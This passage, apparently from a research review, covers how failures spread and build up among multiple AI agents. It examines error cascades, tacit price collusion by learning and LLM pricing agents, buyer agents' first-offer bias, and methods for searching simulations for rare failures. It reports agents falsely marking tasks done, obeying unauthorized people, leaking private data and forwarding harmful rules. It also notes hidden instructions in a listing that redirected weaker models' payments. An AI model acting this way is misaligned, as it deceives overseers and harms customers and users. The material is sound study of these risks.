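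Errors can also accumulate along a chain when each agent adds a new one. In a third scenario, one agent interprets a technical report on a product, a second turns the interpretation into an advertisement, and a third polishes it. Only the first sees the report. A language model rated the distortion in the final text from 1 to 10, and the averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and only two were inventions. If each of three agents kept a given warning 80% of the time, the warning would reach the final text 51% of the time. But the experiment did not compare the chain with a single agent writing an advertisement directly from the report, so some of the distortion may come from the task of writing an advertisement rather than from the handoffs.

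### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents in a much less controlled setting. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents shared one chat server and two shared another.

Most of the failures they describe started with one agent and one person. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems and reported unfinished tasks as finished. These are mainly component faults, which the researchers could have found by testing one agent at a time. A false report of success could start a cascade if other agents relied on it, much as the agents in the AI Village spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had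 invented.

In the case closest to the branching model, an outsider persuaded one agent to adopt a set of rules that later turned harmful. The agent passed the rules to a second agent without being asked. A longer cascade would require the second agent to adopt the rules and pass them on, but the case study does not describe it doing so.

In another case, two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent message and treated their agreement as confirmation. Both had relied on the same check, which would have failed if the message had been true. A threshold model would count them as two independent neighbours, even though they were in effect one source of evidence.

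Corrections also spread between agents. The same researcher made similar requests to two agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. One refused and the other complied. When they later compared notes unprompted, the agent that had refused warned the other, which said it would refuse such requests in future. A simulation of this would have to let warnings spread along the same links as errors. The case also shows that p can differ between two copies of one model, presumably because their earlier conversations differ.

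Some problems fit neither model. One agent mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Another agent correctly worked out what was happening but did not step in, and the confusion ended after about six minutes.

The study can't be used to estimate p or R, because it was designed to find which failures were possible, not how often they occur, and because people started most of the agents' actions. With at most four agents on a server, it also couldn't have shown whether a cascade would die out or keep growing. Its main lesson for modellers is that the links between agents may not be fixed. Russo gives a larger example from July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. A simulation that included only the intended connections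 would have had no links between these agents.

### Do capable agents stop errors by checking?

A serious objection is that cascades may be unlikely if agents check what they receive, even imperfectly. In the branching model with k = 4 and p = 0.3, a check that catches half of the errors lowers R from 1.2 to 0.6, and the average cascade shrinks to 2.5 agents.

Some of the evidence supports it. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly stated false claim into a team's messages, the claim rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one program working on mathematics problems, where the claim reached the final result in 47% of runs. Huang and colleagues' medical team never followed the wrong plan when the doctor was not described as experienced. One of the live agents decoded a disguised message, found harmful instructions in it and refused to forward it to other agents.

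But when Xie and colleagues made the false claim look official or urgent, in most programs it reached the final result in 77–100% of runs. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it hardly helped. In the three programs where they tested this, the final result was free of the error in only 1–19% of runs.

This contrast weakens the calculation above, which assumes that every error has the same chance of getting past every agent. If every agent instead accepts the same fifth of errors and rejects the rest, the average p is still 0.2 and the formula still predicts cascades of about five agents. But most errors would stop at once, and the others would reach every agent connected to the source. Agents that share a model, and therefore its blind spots, are likely to be closer to this second case, so a modeller should give each error its own p instead of using an average.

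Checking can even help an error spread. In Russo's billing example, the second agent ran a test that compared its code with another agent's work instead of with the written specification, so the second agent copied the fault to pass.

Checks against an outside source did much better. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with facts it has already confirmed, looks some of them up, and sends contradicted claims back to the sender. On average, the final result was free of the error in 89–94% of runs, depending on how many claims the program looked up. Each usable result took 1.7 to 4.5 times as much text processing as with self-review. When the program detected bad claims but didn't block them, only 3% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2% with no protection. The program also had a store of reference facts that Xie and colleagues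 had built, and a company whose agents work on new questions may have nothing comparable.

None of this measures how agents treat one another's honest mistakes, which matters most for an ordinary deployment. These mistakes are usually plausible and come from an agent doing its normal job, so other agents may accept them more readily than a crude planted claim. To find out, a company could search its agents' message logs for mistakes that somebody later corrected, and count how many of the agents that received each one then used it. Repeating the count after moving to a more capable model would test the objection directly.

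## Feedback and learning: when agents adapt to one another

Feedback occurs when a system's output changes its later input. For example, robotaxis that stop in a junction can block others, which leads to more requests for help. Similarly, a stop-loss order can trigger a sale that lowers the price and sets off more stop-loss orders. The agents in both examples follow fixed rules, so a modeller who knows the rules can work out when the loop will run out of control. Agents that learn also change their rules in response to one another, so the harmful behaviour may not exist when the simulation starts, and no test at that point could find it.

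Economists have studied this most closely in pricing software. They worry about tacit collusion, in which competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to. Antitrust law mostly targets explicit agreements, and programs that learn to keep prices high by trial and error don't make any.

### A market with two learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. In every period, both firms set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

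q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1].

A lower price attracts customers from the rival and also some who would have bought nothing. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm can increase its profit for that period by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, 1.92, the two firms' combined profit is as high as possible. With 100 customers, the profits are:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
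|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.92, either can gain by cutting its price to 1.66, as long as the other does not respond. If the other responds by cutting its own price for several periods, the first firm may lose more than it gained. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on the threat of such a response.

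Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, to set its price. Its program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price the firm could charge now. With 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of all future profit from charging that price after that pair of previous prices, with each period's profit counting 95% as much as the previous period's.

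After every period, the program updates the cell that it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new row).

The learning rate, α, is 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose both firms have been earning 32 per period, which is worth 32 / (1 − 0.95) = 640 in total. One program then tries a price cut and earns 41. The cell for that cut also held 640, but the rival tends to respond to low prices, so the best estimate in the new row is only 610. The updated estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 610), or about 637. The estimate has fallen even though the cut raised the program's profit that period.

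The program has to experiment to discover such effects. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−0.000004t), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate in the row. It picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. The initial estimates are calculated as if the rival set prices at random, so at the start neither table contains a strategy for punishing price cuts.

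### Prices and punishments

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. Most sessions ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the main experiment, average profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which is a profit of about 32 in the example above. This percentage stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. When both firms settled on the same constant price, it was most often 1.78 or 1.82.

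To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When the price had been 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own to about 1.54. Both prices then rose again, usually returning to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices then fell below the forced price, which suggests that the programs weren't just drifting back to their old prices.

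Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profits. When each period's profit counted only 35% as much as the previous period's, the gain dropped to 16%, most of which could have come from rounding prices to the 15 allowed values. These comparisons are good evidence that the threat of punishment sustained the high prices. The programs' strategies were often imperfect, however, and were best responses to each other in only about half the sessions.

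The harm to customers is a system-level failure because the punishments develop only when both sides learn. A program tested against a competitor with a fixed pricing rule would, given enough time, learn its most profitable response, and nothing would look wrong. The effect is weaker with more sellers but does not disappear. The average gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Is the learning too slow and too fragile?

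At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning learns to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. It also objects that the simulated competitors all start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms that algorithm. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate this closely.

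Calvano and colleagues had already discussed the time problem, pointing out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train their software in advance. To test advance training, they gave new partners to programs that had already learned to collude. The gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs then learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, although profits did not fully recover.

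Other work shows how much the results depend on the settings. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a finding that Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting enough, and finds little evidence that firms use this algorithm widely. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the original training, changed the setup slightly and concluded that the programs were easy to fool. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion, so differences between firms do not always help customers.

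High prices can also result from poor learning, when programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites researchers who call this "spurious" collusion, as opposed to "genuine" collusion, which depends on punishment. Customers pay too much in both cases, but spurious collusion should be easier to end, because a competitor with better software could profit from undercutting. A modeller can tell the two kinds apart by forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did.

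A newer algorithm shortens the time considerably. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, which replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks. When it observes the profit from one price, it also updates its estimates for nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single cell. In the same kind of market, two such programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. In 36% of cases, punishments made a price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would typically have raised profit by only a few hundredths of a percent.

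### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which makes it possible to compare the simulations with a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted the software from abrupt changes in their pricing patterns. They then used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits.

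According to the working-paper version by Assad and co-authors, adopting pricing software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. This pattern fits the simulations, in which high prices arise only when two programs respond to each other. If the software simply set better prices, a station without competitors should also have gained.

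The speed of the increase fits less well. Frick estimates that margins took a couple of years to rise, and the stations changed prices about once an hour. That is about 17,500 periods, whereas the newer algorithm took 50,000 and Q-learning took 850,000. The stations' software may therefore have worked differently, perhaps by following rules that a programmer wrote. The field evidence supports the prediction that two adopters raise prices more than one, but it does not show that the stations' programs learned to collude on their own.

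### Language models as sellers

A large language model does not have to start from random prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into the same market for 300 periods, or less than two weeks if prices changed hourly. In each period, an agent receives prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. They don't mention collusion, how demand works or that the competitor is also a computer program. The model itself never changes, so all the learning comes from the price history and the notes.

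Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each, using GPT-4. One prompt told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try aggressive prices and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Average prices ended above the competitive price of 1.47 under both prompts. The second prompt produced an average of 1.69, while the first produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026 they retested the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

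The agents' notes suggest that prices rose partly because the agents were avoiding price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted from there. The agent set higher prices than it had in the original run. This shows that such a sentence can raise prices, but not that it explains most of the increase, since only one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars.

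Results vary between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price. A company that tested its pricing agent with one model and one prompt would therefore learn little about another combination.

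Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that real competitors are less alike than simulated ones, and that this makes collusion harder. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one difference between agents at a time. They prompted "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

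| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

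Most of the differences weakened collusion, but several still left customers paying noticeably more than under competition. A gap in ability did not change the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The figures below 5% may not be meaningful, because the agents' prices were accurate only to within 5% in simple tests with known answers.

Fish and colleagues found that patience had less effect. When they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed. However, that was a mild instruction, whereas Keppo and colleagues changed the period over which the agent was supposed to maximise profit. The two models may also respond differently to such instructions.

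Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Charging agents for expected legal damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that entered the market at random worked best. Random entry and exit also hindered collusion most among the changes Calvano and colleagues simulated, cutting the profit gain to under 60%. Entry is harder for a regulator to control than the wording of a prompt, but these results suggest that changing the market or the agents' incentives works better than asking agents not to collude.

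### Magentic Marketplace: buyers who take the first offer

Sellers also adapt to the way buyers choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which LLM agents act for both buyers and sellers. An assistant agent has a customer's request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It can search for businesses, message their agents, and pay for an offer. A service agent knows its own business's menu, prices and facilities, and can reply with messages and offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them fictional.

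A purchase counts as a success only if it includes every item and facility the customer wanted. The customer's benefit is then twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything is missing, the customer loses the price paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse with ordinary search, and lengthening the list of results from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

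The agents' largest bias was toward the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold. Even in the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 choosing a building contractor, 60% of purchases went to the first offer and 13.3% to the third. For the strongest models, the order of the search results mattered much less. Instructions hidden in a business's description could also redirect all payments by some of the weaker models to that business.

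Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equally good, but it does if a better one arrives later. It also changes what sellers have reason to improve. In the GPT-4.1 case, a contractor that replied first instead of third would get more than four times as many jobs without changing its price or its work. Sellers that learn from their sales would probably compete on speed, and customers would then be worse off even if the buying agents behaved as before.

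The experiments do not simulate that last step. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static, because neither the agents nor the market adapts to earlier purchases. A modeller could add this step by letting service agents spend money on either faster replies or lower prices, and running the market repeatedly over a few hundred simulated days. The modeller would first need to measure the size of the bias again, since the models in the experiments date from 2025.

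### Self-driving cars that learn their routes

Drivers affect one another through congestion, because a road that is fast one day attracts more cars the next. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers who make the same trip every day through Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each driver has three possible routes, and the traffic simulator SUMO calculates how long every trip takes.

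A simulated human driver keeps an expected time for each route. After a trip, the expected time for that route becomes 80% of the old value plus 20% of the time the trip took. The driver usually picks the route with the shortest expected time, with some randomness. Each self-driving car has its own neural network, which learns from experience and receives information about the routes that recently departed vehicles took.

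The simulation had three stages. For the first 1,000 days, all the drivers were human. Then self-driving cars replaced 377 of them and learned for 3,000 days while the remaining humans' expectations stayed fixed. For the last 2,000 days, both groups learned. The middle stage resembles training a fleet against a fixed model of human drivers, and the final stage shows what happens when the humans respond.

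Akman and colleagues tested six rewards. The table compares average travel times before the switch and at the end for three of them.

| Reward for each self-driving car | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

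The selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to slower ones. Overall traffic improved slightly, so a city that looked only at the total would miss that the selfish cars had gained at the human drivers' expense. Three other rewards that gave weight to a car's own travel time had almost the same effects.

Cars rewarded for shortening everyone's trips made traffic slower, the opposite of what a designer would have expected from reading the reward alone. This is probably because one car's choice barely affects the average trip, so the car can learn little from the reward about whether it chose well. Another reward was also based half on everyone's travel time, but the other half was based on the car's own trip, which gave the car a clear signal to learn from.

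The final stage also mattered for the harmful cars, which slowed human drivers more once those drivers began to adapt. A test against fixed human behaviour would have underestimated the damage.

The small differences are weak evidence about real cities. Akman and colleagues ran each case three times, with the same drivers and only three routes per trip. Without congestion, the trips take from about 40 seconds to just over three minutes, and 0.7% of three minutes is little more than a second. The effects also varied between trips, and some human drivers got faster. The large slowdowns from the other two rewards are harder to attribute to chance.

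### A recommender and its user

A recommender system learns from what its users click, while what it shows them may change what they like. A small model with invented numbers is enough to show the loop. A website shows a user a page that mixes news and sport. Let s be the share of the page that is news, and x the chance that the user clicks on a news item. The chance of a click on a sport item is 1 − x. After each visit, the ranking program gives news the same share of the next page as it had of the clicks:

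next s = s × x / [s × x + (1 − s) × (1 − x)].

Meanwhile, the user's taste moves a fifth of the way towards the mix on the page:

next x = x + 0.2 × (s − x).

Suppose the user slightly prefers news, with x = 55%, but the first page is only 40% news. If the user's taste never changed, the ranking program would correct this, and news would fill more than half the page after three visits and 97% after 20. When taste does change, the early pages, which are mostly sport, weaken the preference for news before the program has adjusted to it. After 20 visits the page is almost entirely sport, and the chance of a click on a news item has fallen to 11%.

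The user clicks on 49% of items at first and 89% after 20 visits. If the user's taste had stayed fixed, the figure after 20 visits would have been 55%. A company that judged the ranking program by its clicks would therefore prefer the version that changed the user's taste.

Much of the problem comes from the ranking rule, which ignores how many items of each kind the user had a chance to click. If the program instead compares clicks per item shown, the page and the user's taste both settle at 52.5% news. In this model, correcting the program prevents the extreme result even though the user remains just as easy to influence.

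The weakest assumption is the speed at which taste follows the page. If taste moves a tenth of the way toward the page at each visit instead of a fifth, the same user ends up with a page full of news. Real users may also get bored and want more of whatever is missing, and friends, jobs and other websites influence them too. The page's effect on taste is hard to measure from ordinary click records, because the two change together. A company could instead show randomly chosen users different mixes for a few weeks, then give everyone the same page and compare what they click.

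## How to search a simulation for failures nobody specified

The recommender model ends with a page full of sport or a page full of news, depending on how quickly the user's taste follows the page. A single run shows only one of these outcomes, because it follows one history under one set of assumptions. That is of little use to a modeller who doesn't yet know what kind of failure to expect. The modeller has to choose which settings, seeds and disturbances to try, and what to record.

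Recording the wrong thing can hide a failure that the simulation produces. When the Gradient Institute's imaginary stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, a program that counts violations of the $10,000 approval rule records none. Saving every action is safer, because the modeller can then measure something new in an old run. Some signs of trouble, such as a quantity that keeps growing, activity that stops, or results that fall into two separate groups when only the seed changes, can also be measured without naming the failure first. The six failure modes that Reid and colleagues list suggest further measurements, such as how often several agents make the same mistake on the same input.

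### Sweeps and samples

A parameter sweep is the simplest way to cover many settings. In NetLogo's BehaviorSpace, the modeller lists the values of each setting, the number of repetitions and the measurements to save, and the program runs every combination. For the retailer with the unsold games consoles, the order could vary from 100 to 400 in steps of 50, and the price rise from 0 to 250% in steps of 25 points. That makes 77 combinations, or 1,540 runs with 20 seeds per combination.

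It is important to vary the settings together. With the earlier figures, the number of unsold consoles is:

| | Old price | Price up 250% |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Order of 400 | 0 | 360 |

Changing the order alone makes no difference, and changing the price alone leaves only 60 consoles. Someone who varied one setting at a time from the shop's normal state would therefore never see the full warehouse.

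The number of runs in a full sweep grows quickly. Five settings with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and running each combination with 20 seeds takes two million runs, or 23 days at one run per second. Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay, Beckman and Conover published in 1979, needs far fewer runs. It divides the range of each setting into as many equal intervals as there are runs and draws one value from each interval. With 200 runs, it covers 200 different values of every setting, whereas a grid with three values per setting takes 243 runs and covers only three. If a failure occurs whenever one setting is in a certain twentieth of its range, it would appear in about ten of the 200 runs, but the grid could miss it.

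The sample is much less likely to catch failures that occur only when several settings are bad at once. If three settings must each be in the worst tenth of their range, one combination in 1,000 fails, and 200 runs have about an 18% chance of including a failure.

### Which settings matter and where outcomes turn bad

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each setting contributes to differences in the outcome. The average of the four cases in the table is 105 unsold consoles. The price moves the result by 105 in either direction, the order by 75, and the interaction between the two by 75. The usual method compares the squares of these numbers, so the price accounts for about half of the variation, the order for a quarter, and the interaction for a quarter.

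A common version of variance-based sensitivity analysis takes n × (k + 2) runs, where k is the number of settings and n is the base sample size. Five settings with n = 1,000 take 7,000 runs. The modeller can then drop the settings that hardly affect the results. But a setting that matters in only one run out of a thousand contributes little to the total variation, even if that run is a disaster, so dropping it could remove the failure from the search.

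Scenario discovery looks for the region of settings in which outcomes turn bad, using only existing runs. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described it in 2010 as a tool for policy planning. A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one setting, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The result is a "box", such as "price rise above this and order above that".

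Suppose sales fall by about 1.8% for each 1% rise in price, so that demand drops from 400 consoles to 40 over the whole price range. Suppose also that a run fails if at least 200 consoles are unsold. If the runs evenly cover the ranges of price rises and order sizes, 30% of them fail. Nearly every run fails in the box with a price rise of at least 100% and an order of at least 300 consoles, but that box contains only 66% of all failures. Lowering the limits to 75% and 250 consoles gives a larger box that contains 95% of the failures, and 82% of the runs in it fail. The shop's staff could use the larger box as a rule against raising the price by 75% or more while an order of 250 or more consoles is on its way.

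A box works less well if the failures lie along a curve or in several places. It also describes only the runs the modeller already has, so it can't reveal a failure that none of them contains.

### Looking for rare failures

Suppose an error does harm only if it crosses six handoffs in a row, and each handoff transmits it 10% of the time. It then causes harm once in a million runs, too rarely for ordinary sampling. Importance sampling makes transmission more likely in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. If the modeller raises the transmission rate to 50%, the error crosses all six handoffs in one run out of 64, and each harmful run counts as (0.1 / 0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a run. About 100 of 6,400 runs are harmful, and 100 × 0.000064 / 6,400 gives the correct rate of one in a million.

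This requires knowing the probability of each random event, and a modeller often doesn't know how likely a language model was to give a particular reply. Splitting doesn't require these probabilities. The modeller saves every run in which the error crosses the first handoff, starts new copies from those points, saves the copies in which it crosses the second, and so on. With 1,000 copies at each of the six stages, the error should cross the handoff in about 100 copies each time, so 6,000 short runs are enough for a rough estimate. This works with LLM agents if the program can restore their memories and messages, much as Fish and colleagues rewound their pricing agents.

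In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm learns to cause the failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to look for near-collisions that a new aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, would fail to prevent. The algorithm replaces the simulator's random draws with its own choices, such as how each pilot manoeuvres. Its score for a run is

score = sum of the log-probabilities of its choices + a bonus for a failure, or − a penalty for how far the run stayed from one.

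The penalty guides the algorithm towards failure, and the log-probabilities guide it towards more likely paths. For example, one path to failure might need a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while another might need three events with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The log-probabilities add up to −9.2 for the first path and −6.9 for the second, so the algorithm ranks the second higher, which is ten times as likely. This suits the search for system-level failures, many of which consist of several ordinary events that coincide.

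The search can take thousands of runs, and it finds a path to failure without estimating how often failures occur. It may also return small variations on one path until the modeller penalises repeats. Above all, someone has to define the failure and a way to measure how far a run is from it. A general sign of trouble, such as the length of the longest queue, can serve as a rough definition. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed for evolving robots' behaviour, needs no definition of failure because it rewards runs for differing from earlier ones, whether or not they do any harm. A person then has to go through the results, and most of the strange runs will probably be harmless.

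### Injecting faults

A modeller can also introduce faults deliberately, such as silencing an agent or delaying, duplicating or falsifying its messages, and compare the result with an undisturbed run on the same seed. This doesn't require a theory of why the fault would happen. With 20 possible faults there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing every single fault, pair and triple takes 1,350 runs per seed. That is easy with rule-based agents but expensive with language models, which also need several repetitions because their replies vary.

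In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which LLM agents exchanged messages and had to agree on a number. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. In some runs, a few agents were "Byzantine", meaning that they may behave arbitrarily or deceive the others. These agents made agreement less likely, but groups without them also often failed, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions, not agreement on a corrupted value. A program that checked only whether the final number was valid could have missed them.

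### Changing the number of agents

The number of agents is a setting too, and a small test may not show how a large deployment will behave. In Wang and Saxena's market, going from 100 agents to 200 made rare crashes common.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in August 2026), studied how a group's size affects its ability to agree. Öz (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Initially, half of the agents support one meaningless option, such as "k", and half support another, such as "z". The program then repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asks it to choose one of the two options. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to agree.

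Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports the second. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, an agent picks each option half the time. If β is 2 and 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2 and an agent picks that option 69% of the time.

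The formula also shows why larger groups are less likely to agree completely. Even when the whole group agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% if β is 2. If every agent chose once, a group of 50 would have about one dissenter and a group of 500 about nine. Complete agreement becomes very unlikely once the expected number of dissenters is well above one, so a group of N agents needs a β of at least about ½ × ln N to reach it. That is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also falls as the group grows, which makes complete agreement even less likely in large groups.

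De Marzo and colleagues estimated a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. When they split 150 Llama agents by their choices and let each group continue separately, the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. A test with ten agents would not have shown this.

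There is little data for the largest groups. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement was measured in five runs for most group sizes, but in only three for 500 agents and one for 1,000. Claude 3 Opus was left out of the comparison of group sizes because of its cost. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. More capable models generally stayed united in larger groups, so the limits on group size may be much higher for current models.

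De Marzo told Öz that a population of individually aligned agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither option was better than the other. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the agents' preference for "yes" was so strong that the formula no longer fitted, and some agents went against even a unanimous group. Agents with a reason to prefer one option may therefore conform much less.

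Large groups have more trouble on other tasks. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents that had to coordinate by exchanging messages or files. It concludes that coordination among 50 or 100 agents is largely beyond the models it tested, though each configuration ran only once. The way agents communicate also matters. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most open models failed to reach consensus unless all the agents could communicate with one another, and for most of them, talking only to neighbours led to smaller groups than not communicating at all. To learn how a deployment will behave at full size, a modeller should therefore increase the number of agents in large steps, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, and keep the real task and communication channels.

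### What a search without failures proves, and what it costs

If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 / n. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If each run represents one day at one site, a company with 100 sites could then have about 36 failures a year. A single failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7 / n. The approximation is too crude for very small n, where the exact formula gives 26% for ten clean runs and 95% for one.

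The bound applies only to independent runs with conditions drawn at random, in the proportions expected in real use. A run with a hundred agents, or one that simulates a hundred days, still counts as one run. Runs from adaptive stress testing don't count, because the algorithm chose their conditions. The bound also covers only failures that the simulation can produce and that the recorded measurements would reveal.

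A bound like this is expensive to establish with language models. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, each agent receives a list of all the others, so doubling the group doubles both the number of calls and the length of the list in each call. If 1,000 agents each choose ten times, the models process nearly ten million lines. At five tokens (word fragments) per line and a dollar per million tokens, one run costs about $50 and 3,000 runs cost $150,000.

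Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, proposes a method that needs fewer calls to the language model. The modeller asks the model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them, and runs the simulation with the formula. Wang and Saxena did something similar with their stored probabilities. According to Itkin, whether this works depends on what each agent perceives. If every agent reacts to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, the error of a formula for the average agent shrinks in proportion to 1 / √N. If agents react to their own neighbours or communities, averaging discards the differences that drive their behaviour, and the error stops shrinking or grows.

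Itkin also recommends replacing the agents with ones whose choices don't respond to anything before attributing a result to the original agents. In EconAgent, a simulated economy with LLM households, a well-known relation between unemployment and output still appeared after this replacement, because it followed from the simulator's accounting. The check is useful for any search, since a failure that still appears is probably a product of the environment.

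A fitted formula can only select from the actions the modeller offered when collecting the decisions, so it will never produce a new one. It is best for scanning many settings. The modeller can then rerun the ones that look dangerous with the real language model.

### Emergence AI's simulated towns

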